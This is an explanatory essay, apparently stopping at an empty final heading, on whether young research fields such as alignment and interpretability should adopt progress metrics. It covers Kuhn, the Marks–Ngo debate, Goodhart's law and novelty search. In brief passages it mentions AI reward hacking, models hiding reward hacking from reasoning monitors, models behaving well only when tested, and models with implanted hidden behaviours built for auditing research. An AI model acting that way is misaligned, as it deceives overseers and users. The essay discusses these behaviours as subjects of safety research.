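# Progress metrics in young research fields: when they help, when they mislead, and what makes one good

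## What are a progress metric and a pre-paradigmatic field?

A progress metric is a number that a research community treats as evidence of progress. If a new method improves the number, people in the field accept the method as an advance, sometimes before anyone can explain why it works. Engineers who make AI systems run faster use throughput, the amount of work a system completes per second. Designers of language models use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Many respected disciplines, such as history, have no progress metric.

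Choosing a metric is hardest in a young field. Its members may not yet agree on what they are studying, so they would have to choose a metric before they understand what it should measure. AI researchers often call a field without this agreement pre-paradigmatic, a word they take from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn.

### Science before its first paradigm

In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used "normal science" to mean research that builds on a past achievement that a community accepts as its foundation. Such an achievement is a paradigm if it was striking enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and left them plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* did this for the study of light. A paradigm in this sense is a worked example before it is a set of rules. Students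 learn the theory, instruments and applications together from the same examples, and afterwards seldom argue about fundamentals.

Kuhn's best-known example of a science without a paradigm is electrical research in the first half of the eighteenth century, when nearly every important experimenter had his own view of what electricity was. One school took attraction and the generation of electricity by rubbing as the basic phenomena. It treated repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had only recently discovered. Another school considered attraction and repulsion equally basic but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. A third thought of electricity as a fluid running through conductors, which explained conduction but not many attractions and repulsions. These men did real experiments and mostly read one another's work, but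 they had no common standard by which one school's success had to count as success for the others.

A researcher studying electricity in the 1730s who wanted a progress metric would have had to choose between attraction, repulsion and conduction, and that would have meant siding with one school of thought. The researcher might also have missed an important observation. Kuhn noted that almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being attracted to it. Writers left this out because it looked like a mechanical effect.

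The disagreement ended because one school made progress. Several experimenters thought electricity was a fluid and tried to bottle it, and in the early 1740s this led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was the best argument for his theory, which became the paradigm even though it never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Electricians now had an idea of which experiments were worth doing, so they built special equipment and studied a few chosen phenomena in far more detail than before.

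According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm suggests new puzzles, suggests ways of attacking them, and supplies the standard for judging a proposed solution. A progress metric would serve as that standard, which a field lacks before its first paradigm. *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?* (2025), a critique of how computer scientists have borrowed the term, includes Kuhn's remark that pre-paradigm periods are full of "deep debates over legitimate methods, problems, and standards of solution".

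Kuhn's scheme fits AI research only loosely. His examples come from the natural sciences, and when he described how specialist journals and societies form, he made an exception for medicine, technology and law because they exist mainly to meet an outside need. Much AI safety research looks more like those fields. The narrower observation that carries over is that people can work hard and competently for decades without a shared way to tell whose work is better.

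### The parts of a progress metric

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Sam Marks, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, calls a field "numbers-go-up" if its members agree that work improving certain numbers is probably progress. Marks gives language model design as a leading example, with perplexity as the number.

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each token, a word or piece of a word). Perplexity summarises how much probability the model gave to the words that really came next, and lower is better: a perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words. For a text of N words,

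$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

If a model gives the four words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4.

A progress metric needs a target, the thing the field cares about, as well as a formula. Marks described the true goal of this research as something like building network designs that "more efficiently learn rich representations". Researchers can't measure that directly, so they use perplexity as a proxy, a quantity they can measure and expect to move with the target. A metric's validity is how well it measures the property it is meant to measure.

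Test conditions matter just as much. Marks specified perplexity after "compute-optimal" training, which means dividing each design's computing budget between model size and amount of training text in the most efficient proportion. Without that condition, or with unequal budgets, a team could win by buying more computers. The test text must also be the same for everyone and absent from the training data, because a model that had memorised it would score very well despite having learned little. A benchmark is a task, a data set and a scoring rule that researchers fix so that they can compare different methods.

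The last part is social, because anyone can publish a benchmark, but its score becomes a progress metric only when the community agrees to judge work by it. In a comment on the online essay *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, one reader suggested that Kuhn's paradigms are about how groups, rather than individual scientists, decide that work is good, and that groups agree far more easily on external criteria. A progress metric is about as external as a criterion can be. Perplexity has this kind of standing. Marks considered it so trusted that researchers can mostly treat lowering it as their end goal without harm, though he granted that someone determined to game it probably could. His evidence is conversation with colleagues and his own view of the field.

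### Measuring to learn and measuring to rank

Scientists measured things long before anyone ranked research by a score, and someone can object to progress metrics without objecting to measurement. Interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, has an example. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied a network that recognises images and argued that some of its neurons, the simple units that make up each layer, detect curves. To test this, the researchers took pictures that made one such neuron respond strongly and rotated them. The response faded, and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond instead. The researchers were checking whether their account of the neuron was true, and had no interest in making its response higher or lower. If rotating the pictures had not changed the response, that would have counted against their account.

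A metric for ranking research specifies whether higher or lower values are better. Researchers can use perplexity on legal documents to learn something about what a model has picked up, or they can use it to rank rival designs. They usually discover a fault in a measurement made for learning when a prediction fails, but a fault in a ranking metric leads people to work on exploiting it, because doing so improves their ranking.

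### Why people call alignment and interpretability pre-paradigmatic

Olah and colleagues found Kuhn's description of fields without a paradigm "eerily reminiscent" of interpretability. Researchers did not agree on what the objects of study were or which methods to use, and "there isn't a shared sense of how to evaluate work in interpretability". Olah and colleagues described two common proposals for evaluation. Machine learning researchers wanted a benchmark, while researchers in human-computer interaction wanted to test explanations on users. Olah and colleagues preferred to study networks as biologists study organisms, making falsifiable claims about small parts of them. Kuhn had described this kind of disagreement, in which each group brings standards from its own discipline.

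Alignment is the research problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, though there are other definitions. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, framed the problem as keeping highly capable systems acceptably compatible with human values, including under attack and in unfamiliar conditions, which is a different and larger demand. The research group Dovetail, in its entry *Pre-paradigmatic*, described alignment as lacking generally accepted concepts, theories and methods. Dovetail's own specialty, agent foundations (the theory of what makes something an agent with goals), is in the same position, but Dovetail added that people in that field broadly agree on which phenomena and problems need a paradigm.

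Navaie argues that the metrics of ordinary AI research are not enough for alignment. A benchmark score shows what a system can do on average, but alignment researchers need evidence of what it will not do, even in rare cases and even if it behaves well only because it is being tested. A success rate of 99.9 per cent would be excellent for most purposes, but the remaining 0.1 per cent could include the failure that matters most. This is a good argument against relying on averages, though it leaves open whether a metric based on worst cases could work.

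Six years after *Zoom In*, interpretability has many more metrics but still no common one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in November, lists several benchmarks for the field but reports that different methods still use incompatible metrics. Researchers score sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into many simpler components, on how accurately they rebuild that activity from few components. They score circuits, small sub-networks that they believe are responsible for some behaviour, on how much of that behaviour the circuits reproduce. They score steering vectors, patterns added to the activity to push the model one way, on how far behaviour changes. All three can be used to steer a model's output, but it remains hard to compare how useful they are. Much as with the electricians, each approach does best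 on the phenomenon it started from.

Barez and colleagues proposed testing all methods together on five dimensions, including whether a finding survives a change of random seed and whether it helps people predict what a model will do. They acknowledged that nobody has yet turned these dimensions into shared benchmarks or settled whether explanations of a network's workings have an objective right answer. They also counted six diverging research orientations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rated four common families of methods for falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and none met all three standards. Those ratings are judgements, but they also suggest that the field is pre-paradigmatic.

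Researchers have moved somewhat towards agreement, at least inside companies. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems on which it could measure progress empirically. A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic had made a comparable shift, from a long-term plan to understand networks fully to safety work that could be useful immediately or within 18 months. Both teams want quicker feedback from practice, but that doesn't mean the field agrees on what the feedback should be.

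Nanda's talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gave proxy tasks a central place. A proxy task is an objective task that researchers can study today and that they hope tracks a target they cannot measure directly. Many proxy tasks in alignment use a model organism, an AI model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. Because the makers know the flaw, they can check whether someone else's method finds or fixes it, as a proxy for finding or fixing flaws that nobody planted.

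### Goodhart's law and the two questions

Any proxy can stop tracking its target, and pressure to improve the proxy makes this more likely. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". (Strathern's "target" is the number people aim at; elsewhere in this report, it is the thing they care about.) For example, a school that trains pupils for one exam can raise their scores without teaching them more, which makes the scores a worse measure of what they have learned. The strength of this tendency varies. Marks observed that, in practice, researchers who train language models don't spend their days finding tricky ways to cheat on perplexity.

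A young field faces two questions about progress metrics. The first is whether it should have one at all while its members still disagree about what they are studying. The second is which number, recorded under what conditions, tracks the target well enough to be trusted. A person can favour measuring in general and still reject every metric proposed, and two people can easily end up arguing about different questions. When Marks proposed a metric for part of alignment research in August 2025 and the researcher Richard Ngo objected, Marks complained that he had meant to defend only that metric, while Ngo was attacking metrics in general.

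## What does a young field lose by having no progress metric?

Marks begins his case for a metric in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* with an imagined conversation of a kind he thinks alignment researchers keep having. A researcher, Alice, tells a friend that she wants AI systems to behave robustly as their developers intend. The friend asks whether she means stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules, or fixing particular bad habits, such as sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them) or reward hacking (getting a task marked as done without doing what the user wanted). Alice says she doesn't really mean the first, and although some people work on the second, she regards those habits as test cases for a general solution. If a method cured reward hacking but had no effect on sycophancy, it might not be "real" progress, and she would have to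 know how it worked before she could tell.

According to Marks, people who design language models or make them run faster don't have this problem. He thinks the confusion harms alignment in four ways, and Ngo replied to each.

### Attracting newcomers

Without a progress metric, a young field is hard to grow. Researchers who can't describe their problem will struggle to recruit others to it, and the junior people who join are unsure what to work on. In a field with a metric, a newcomer can look up the best published score, try a change and see whether the score improves, without first forming an opinion about the field's foundations.

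In the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, drafted in 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argue more broadly that metrics drive all of machine learning, so anyone who wants to popularise a new subfield has to turn its problem into a benchmark. Researchers have many problems to choose from, and a benchmark gives them a clear task and a result they can explain to anyone. A problem without one tends to attract less attention, however important it is.

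A poor benchmark may not help much either. Hendrycks and Woodside think that a benchmark's influence behaves like a product of many factors, including ease of use, cost and connection with a real problem, so a single factor near zero can leave it with no influence. Researchers also prefer benchmarks that others already use, so much of the advice in *Devising ML Metrics* is about attracting people. It recommends reporting one overall number, because researchers won't remember a dozen, and making the test hard enough that current methods score low, because a score of 90 per cent suggests that little remains to be done.

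If researchers follow benchmarks, though, they will follow bad ones too. Like Hendrycks and Woodside, Ngo believes that metrics steer attention, but he thinks they have already steered AI researchers badly. Commenting on Nanda and colleagues' announcement of their turn to pragmatic interpretability, he argued that AI researchers spent the field's first few decades trying to understand cognition, then put this aside with the rise of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) to "optimize for more legible metrics". He admitted that such a story is easy to construct in hindsight.

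Ngo thinks newcomers should be unsure what to work on, because the field is very confusing and extra confidence would make them worse at finding the truth. He wants them to see their job as understanding misalignment better than anyone else does, not as improving proxies that someone else designed. He even welcomes the difficulty of growing the field, because when a field advances quickly, its concepts move away from those of outsiders, and the easiest way to close the gap is to stop advancing. He imagines someone telling Einstein that thought experiments about riding light beams are too unquantifiable and make physics hard to grow.

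This is a good argument against false confidence, but a newcomer who is rightly unsure which approach will succeed still needs a problem to start on. Being hard to enter also isn't a sign that a field is progressing rapidly, since muddled fields are hard to enter too. Ngo does show that growth is only worth having if the new people do useful work.

The shortage of AI safety benchmarks has eased. *Race to the top benchmarks for AI safety*, an earlier essay, called them "still rare". *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (January 2026) reviewed 210 of them and documented many failures and limitations. Newcomers now have plenty of scores they could try to improve, but the field hasn't agreed on which ones matter.

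### Choosing which research to back

Second, without a metric it is harder to decide where money and staff should go. Marks asks whether debate (a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge supervise them) is promising, and whether interpretability is, or only some kinds of it. He complains that everyone argues about this because nobody can measure it.

A field can lack a progress metric even when its researchers measure things. Several teams have methods that change a model's behaviour by disturbing its internal activity. One of these, fuzzing, adds random noise to see whether the model reveals information it would normally suppress. Each team reports numbers from a test it built for its own method, so all the methods can look successful while nobody can say which is best or whether together they amount to progress. Marks thinks researchers in model diffing,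 the study of how two models differ, have even less basis for judging progress. He expects most of them would test a technique by applying it to some models and seeing whether the results look right.

Ngo replied that finding it hard to tell which bets are paying off is "just the correct epistemic state to be in". He granted that much of the arguing is unproductive, but thought that designing the best available metric and then optimising hard for it would be far less productive. He would rather see junior researchers disagree and pursue whichever bets they believe in. His preference for variety is reasonable, because when nobody knows which approach will work, a field is less likely to miss the right one by spreading its people across several than by moving everyone to whichever scores best on a doubtful metric.

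Marks answered that Ngo had described conditions that a healthy pre-paradigmatic field should expect, but had not shown that changing them would be bad. All else equal, Marks argued, an advance is good if it makes it easier to discern correctly which bets are succeeding. Marks has the stronger argument, although a lot depends on the word "correctly". Uncertainty can be justified by the evidence and still do harm. A funder who can pay ten researchers has to divide them between debate and interpretability this year, even if nobody knows which split is best. Of the four losses, this is the one Ngo's replies weaken least, because he objects only to resolving the uncertainty with a bad metric.

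### Deference, and results that outsiders can't check

Marks argues that without an agreed measure of progress, a small group of thought leaders ends up guiding the field. They have limited time to advise projects and start new lines of research, so they become a bottleneck. They also don't all agree with each other, so some of them must be wrong.

Ngo doesn't think a metric that the community agrees on would solve this. "Science works precisely because it's not consensus-backed," he wrote. A scientist with an unpopular theory can win by making powerful new predictions without anyone approving in advance which quantity the theory should predict, whereas a metric needs that approval. Someone who believes the community is studying the wrong thing will probably score badly on its metric, and the bad score will look like a refutation. Ngo considers work towards a pre-specified metric to be engineering.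 He is glad that some people do it, for example in cybersecurity, but he doesn't expect them to get far without a firm scientific foundation.

Another commenter in the same discussion accepted the word "engineering" but drew the opposite conclusion. This person argued that alignment is mainly engineering because the aim is to build AI systems with particular properties, and science is needed only where the problem demands it. The commenter added that an engineering project should try not to depend on a few great researchers with unusual judgement.

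The commenter also argues that in most fields it is much easier to verify a result than to produce a good theory, which is why scientists can ignore their elders and test any claim they doubt. If alignment results are hard to verify, the only people who can judge a theory are the few who could have come up with a good one, and everyone else has to trust them. If this is right, a field gains the independence that Ngo admires once outsiders can check its results, and a metric is one way to make that possible.

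The commenter added that engineering can run well ahead of science. Steam engines, for example, pumped water out of mines for about a century before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics. But the engineers could see whether the water came up, while alignment researchers often have no comparable way to see whether their methods work.

Some kinds of alignment research are harder to check than others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates work that people judge by a clear number from what he calls, more loosely than Kuhn did, normal science, in which experiments or mathematics constrain ideas even without a number to improve. He puts philosophy and forecasting in a third category, conceptual research, because evaluators can do little except think and argue. The classification depends on how others can check the work, not on how much thought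 went into it. Einstein, in Ngo's example, didn't need a metric. His theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could test it with predictions and mathematics, so it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense.

Carlsmith thinks that a lot of alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He worries more about the conceptual part, such as attempts to define agency or to assess safety plans that nobody can yet test. The argument from verifiability is strongest for this part, where a metric is also hardest to build. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks of how well AI models reason about questions that lack practical empirical feedback. The resulting scores may help if AI systems come to do conceptual research, but they can't show whether a particular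 theory of agency is right.

A metric may also just shift the deference to the people who choose it and build the tests, and the field will probably trust the same leaders to do that. In the discussion of the announcement by Nanda and colleagues, one long-standing sceptic blamed a "genius worship culture" for the years in which a single approach dominated interpretability. Researchers had scores to go by during those years. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by the usual scores, and later decided that its progress had been much slower than it could have been. So a metric would remove only part of the third cost. It helps an unknown researcher convince people who have no reason to trust them, but not if the researcher thinks the field has chosen the wrong test.

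### Getting feedback before publication

Marks's last complaint is that a research project by default gets "one bit of supervision", which is how well people receive the finished paper. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A project can take months and involve hundreds of decisions, so the researcher can learn very little from a single verdict at the end about which decisions were mistakes, and by then it is too late to change the project.

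Fixing this requires a test that a researcher can run alone and repeat. Fabien Roger, another alignment researcher, questioned whether automated auditing agents were as important as Marks claimed. Marks answered that human auditors who have played an auditing game once know the answer and can't play it again, so researchers would have to save the game for the end of a project. An automated auditor can start afresh every time. Marks and his colleagues have since released a benchmark of this kind, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which consists of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours.

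Ngo criticized this complaint most harshly, calling Marks's position anti-empirical. He wrote that research projects "get a huge amount of supervision from reality", because scientists observe what happens and build theories that predict it, no matter what anyone else thinks. He added that none of the best scientists in history took their guidance mainly from how peers received their papers. He thought great researchers can tell how good their own work is, and anyone who can't should treat that as the key skill to learn.

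Ngo's literal claim is right, and Carlsmith gives examples that support it. One team trained against bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, and found that this hid the model's reward hacking without removing it. The researchers learned this from their experiment, before any reader had responded to the paper, and they didn't need a metric that the field had agreed to improve. Carlsmith thinks empirical alignment research gets an unusual amount of this kind of feedback, because researchers have direct access to a model's behaviour and internals and can run experiments at the speed of a computer.

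Ngo's reply does assume that researchers are good judges of what their experiments mean. A metric might be most useful to researchers who are poor judges of this and don't realize it.

### Catching researchers who are fooling themselves

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had found it easy to fool themselves when doing research, so they now regard proxy tasks as essential. Before adopting a task, they ask whether success on it would convince them that they had moved closer to their goal.

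Marks had already made a similar argument in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (2025), where he described two fears about interpretability research. One is that an insight may be an illusion. His example is the saliency map, a picture meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision. For a photograph of a bird, the map seems to pick out the silhouette, the eye and the beak. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues applied the technique to a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, and got equally convincing maps. The technique was apparently doing little more than tracing edges.

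The other fear is that an insight may be true but unimportant. Marks imagines someone making a discovery that nobody could use, such as that a rare numerical glitch makes a model's internal representation of the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times larger than it should be.

His remedy for both is to use the insight to solve a problem that no one else can solve, even a toy problem. He pointed out to Ngo that physicists in 1945 proved their insights were sound by causing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. For interpretability, the task should have a goal that doesn't mention interpretability, such as making a model more honest, and the comparison with other methods has to be fair. A researcher who uses a set of honesty examples to alter a model's internals should also try putting those examples in the prompt, training the model on them, and telling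 the model to be honest.

One of Marks's own methods, SHIFT, did poorly by this standard. It was meant to stop a classifier that identifies people's professions from their biographies from learning gender by mistake, which might happen when profession and gender go together in the labelled examples. SHIFT finds units inside the model that seem related to gender and switches them off. Marks later learned that a much simpler method, deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training the classifier, did about as well. He will worry that SHIFT is just "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task on which deletion fails and SHIFT succeeds.

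Ngo could fairly cite the saliency maps, since an ordinary control experiment exposed their flaws without a shared score. SHIFT is a better example for Marks. The method worked, so testing whether it worked would have revealed no problem. The belief that its success required insight into the model's internals came into question only when someone had a rival method for the same task.

Other researchers have asked for a similar check. Barez, Haklay and colleagues argue in a position paper that interpretability lacks evaluation criteria more than it lacks new methods, and that people should judge its insights by whether they enable concrete decisions outside interpretability research. Stephen Casper said in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP that he wanted more work on engineering applications, partly because it would better show whether the field was making progress. One reader of *Downstream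 applications as validation of interpretability* disagreed, arguing that the elegance of information theory was the best predictor of its wide usefulness. Marks replied that plenty of elegant mathematics has no use, and that a few successful applications are stronger evidence.

The fourth cost therefore holds only in a narrower form than Marks gave it. Experimenters already get plenty of feedback, but they may lack a fair comparison with other people's methods. A shared task is enough to provide one, even if the rest of the field doesn't see improving the score as its job. Marks himself is happy for researchers to construct such a task once they have had the insight and know what it should allow them to do.

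## How can measuring too early mislead a young field?

Marks thinks it is even better to specify a problem before anyone has had the insight that solves it, so that the problem can guide other people's work. Ngo objected, citing how the great scientific revolutions happened. People who study neural networks, search algorithms and scientific communities have given other reasons to think an early measure can mislead, and those reasons don't depend on his.

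### Advances that change which numbers matter

According to Ngo, great science comes from new ways of dividing up the world, which can't be compared quantitatively with the old ones. He meant especially what Kuhn called revolutionary science, in which a community gives up one paradigm for another. He argued that the bigger the advance, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it should solve. A biologist in the 1850s could have listed the open questions in biology, but Ngo thought that predicting which of them Darwin's theory would settle, or which problems special relativity would solve in physics, was "about as hard as generating those theories in the first place". He also thought that if physicists had devoted their field to improving metrics just after Galileo, they would have lost most of what came later, because they wouldn't have known which metrics to improve.

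The history of astronomy supports only part of this. Astronomers before and after Copernicus could compare the predicted position of Mars with the observed one, whether they believed that Mars went round the Earth or the Sun. So a measure can remain usable through a scientific revolution if both sides accept the terms that define it. But Copernicus's system of 1543 was not much more accurate than Ptolemy's, and the large gain came with Kepler's tables of 1627. An astronomer who ranked theories by accuracy would eventually have picked the right theory, but for more than eighty years would have had little reason to work on it.

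Marks replied that Ngo was really criticising the use of concrete problems to steer research, whether or not they are quantified. He accepted that a problem chosen in advance may turn out not to matter after a paradigm shift. But if posing problems is worthwhile anyway, Ngo had given no reason to think quantified ones are worse. Ngo himself says that researchers should keep track of the unresolved problems in their field.

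Marks is right about prediction. If nobody could foresee which questions evolution would answer, it makes no difference whether those questions came with numbers. But a problem needs more than a number to be a progress metric, as the orbit of Mercury shows. From 1859 astronomers knew that the point of the orbit closest to the Sun was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. This concrete, quantified problem remained unsolved until Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it in 1915. Einstein used the shift to check a theory he had reached by another route.

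Suppose that physicists had instead made the discrepancy their progress metric. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that it would disappear if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Hall's adjustment was wrong, but it would have earned a nearly perfect score. People can leave a problem on a list alone for decades or decide that it was a bad question. But adopting a metric means agreeing to count any improvement as progress, so physicists would have had to credit Hall.

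Marks described his metric as a special kind of concrete problem, one that everyone in the subfield can work on and that shows gradual progress over many years instead of being solved all at once. Those features make it a useful guide, but they also commit the field to it for longer. Although his reply answers Ngo's argument, the difficulty of abandoning metrics is a better reason to treat them differently from other concrete problems.

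The two also disagreed about whether fields with metrics produce understanding. Marks gave the example of reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards. He thinks researchers who design its algorithms have deep insights into exploration and learning, even if they don't understand the psychology of the systems they train. He compared them to physicists, whose lack of insight into sociology doesn't make physics shallow. Ngo agreed that these researchers have some insights, but replied that Galileo did too.

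The harm from measuring too early depends on whether a field needs a revolution. When Ngo complained elsewhere of a "marginalist" mindset in AI safety, another commenter replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from marginalist approaches. If better versions of existing methods would be enough, a field loses little by adopting a metric that suits those methods. Ngo believes that alignment needs a science of cognition that does not yet exist. If he is right, the loss could be very large.

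### Choosing between hypotheses and finding them

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn (2024) raise a different worry, that researchers may bring the wrong instincts to a young field because most of them trained in mature ones, where other people settled long ago what to measure. They observe that young sciences are often qualitative and become more quantitative as they mature. For example, biologists had to discover cells before doctors could count white blood cells.

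Olah and Jermyn are wary of summary statistics, single numbers that stand for a larger body of data. They illustrate the danger with Anscombe's quartet, four sets of eleven pairs of numbers, x and y, that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. In all four sets, x has a mean of 9 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 11, and y has a mean of 7.50 and a variance of about 4.12. The correlation between x and y is also about 0.82 in every set, and the best-fitting straight line is y = 3 + 0.5x.

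The four sets look very different when graphed. In the first, the points are scattered loosely around the line. In the second, they form a smooth curve that rises and then begins to fall. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a shallower line, and one stray point pulls the fitted line away from them. In the fourth, ten points share the same x value of 8, so the line's slope depends entirely on the eleventh, at x = 19. Anyone who relied on the statistics could make very inaccurate predictions. For the second set, the fitted line gives a y of 13 at x = 20, whereas continuing the curve gives about −1.

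Someone who already suspects a curve can calculate a number that detects curvature and easily separates the second set from the first. But people usually suspect a curve only after looking at the graph. Olah and Jermyn make the same point about whole fields. A mature science often has only a few plausible hypotheses, so researchers can find a quantity on which the hypotheses differ and measure it. Their example is a gravitational-wave experiment that tests general relativity against a rival called Chern-Simons gravity. In a pre-paradigmatic field, nobody knows which hypotheses to consider, and a single number contains too little information to suggest them. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions.

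Numbers were more useful in that case than Olah and Jermyn's brief mention of it suggests. Nineteenth-century physicists calculated that a Sun burning like coal would last only thousands of years, and that one heated by its own contraction would last tens of millions. Many geologists thought the Earth was much older. None of these figures could have suggested nuclear fusion, but together they were a sign that physicists had not yet considered the right explanation. They helped because physicists took the mismatch as a warning. If they had treated the Sun's predicted lifetime as a score, contraction would have counted as a more than thousandfold improvement over coal.

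Olah and Jermyn also explain why researchers use metrics too early. Line graphs and other standard formats usually need a single number, and everyone knows how to read them. They are also easy to defend, since a scientist who uses them is at worst still doing science. In some interpretability papers, Olah and Jermyn see researchers define a metric, assert that it corresponds to a property they care about, and then measure it rigorously. More careful measurement doesn't establish whether the metric tracks that property. Olah and Jermyn call this cargo-cult science, the physicist Richard Feynman's name for work that copies the outward forms of science. They admit that summary statistics have misled them too.

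Olah and Jermyn still want researchers to do quantitative work where it is appropriate, and they warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research". They mostly care about the order of work. They want researchers to look closely at many examples first, then base metrics on what they see, and distrust those metrics to begin with. One commenter on Marks's proposal similarly thought that a field could learn something from the numbers, as long as its members kept in mind that they might not be measuring what they think they are.

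### Objectives that lead away from the goal

An objective can mislead even people who know exactly what they want. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) studied how this happens in evolutionary computation, where a program scores a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of the best ones, and repeats this many times. The score, called fitness, normally measures how close a candidate comes to the objective.

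Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable program guided by fitness won't reach the objective in a reasonable time. This can happen when the stepping stones, the intermediate candidates that lead to a solution, don't score well. Their everyday example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer tries to pull their fingers out. To get free, the wearer has to push their fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards.

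Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the objective and rewards candidates for doing something new. The program keeps an archive of past behaviours. It then scores each new behaviour x by its average distance from the k most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of x. Suppose the candidates are two-legged robots that can't yet walk. An ordinary program might reward the robot that falls furthest forward, which probably doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search rewards any new way of falling, and when the program has exhausted the easy ones, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything different.

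The main experiment used a simulated robot in a maze. A small, evolved neural network steered the robot using six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of scoring. One rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, measured in a straight line, another rewarded them for finishing far from where other robots had finished, and the last assigned scores at random. They kept the rest of the algorithm the same. Both maps had dead ends that led towards the goal, and on the hard map a robot had to pass through areas with much lower fitness to reach it. They also tested a version of the hard map with two walls missing, so that robots could leave the maze.

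| Map | Runs solved when rewarding closeness to the goal | Runs solved when rewarding novelty | Runs solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

Scoring by the objective worked every time on the medium map, but it took about three times as many attempts on average as scoring by novelty (56,334 against 18,274). On the hard map, it did no better than random scoring.

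Straight-line distance was a poor metric for this maze because it ignores the walls. A score based on distance along the corridors would have led robots to the goal, but a programmer needs a map of the maze to write that score. Researchers in a young field don't yet know the route to their goal, so the experiment is relevant to them even if it discredits only a bad metric.

In a follow-up experiment, Lehman and Stanley kept novelty search but described each robot's behaviour only by its fitness, so two robots at the same distance from the goal counted as identical even if they were on opposite sides of it. The program then solved the hard map in only 11 of 40 runs. Losing information doesn't by itself explain the failures, because novelty search still solved the maze when the description recorded only which of 16 large squares a robot had finished in, though it took about three times as long.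 Fitness worked less well because it grouped dead ends with positions that could lead to the goal, whereas each square grouped neighbouring positions.

Stanley has also described a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they found interesting. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Researchers then gave a program the skull as its target and rewarded resemblance to it, but the results were still terrible after 30,000 generations. The pictures that had led to the skull didn't look like skulls, and people had picked them for other reasons.

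Research differs from the maze experiment in at least two ways. First, Lehman and Stanley abandoned the measure of progress but kept a test for success. The program checked whether each robot had reached the goal and stopped when one did. Alignment researchers often have no such check, so they could reach a good solution without recognizing it. Second, the maze allowed far more attempts. A successful run of novelty search on the hard map took about 35,000 of them on average, and no young field can carry out 35,000 research projects.

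The missing walls are an even bigger difficulty. Once robots could leave the maze, they could keep finishing in new places by wandering off across empty ground, and novelty search hardly ever succeeded. The objective did no better there, so this is no argument for going back to it. Research has a similar problem, since it is always possible to write a paper that is new and useless. Novelty search also needs a measure. Lehman and Stanley had to decide which robots counted as similar, and they chose finishing position because they knew that the task was to reach a place. In a pre-paradigmatic field, people disagree about this kind of choice.

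Unlike the program, researchers can also understand their situation, so they can recognise a dead end and turn back even though their score will fall. And Lehman and Stanley built the hard map to be deceptive, so their result proves that deceptive objectives exist but doesn't show how common they are in science. The result is still a reason for caution about low scores, because a new approach that does badly on the field's metric may be a failure or a stepping stone, and researchers can't tell which from the metric alone.

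Researchers who work on novelty search give their simulated robots no objective, but they still have a clear question of their own and use shared tests to compare answers. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026), for example, treats the deceptive maze as a representative benchmark for these algorithms, with variations in the start, the target and the layout.

### Agreeing too soon

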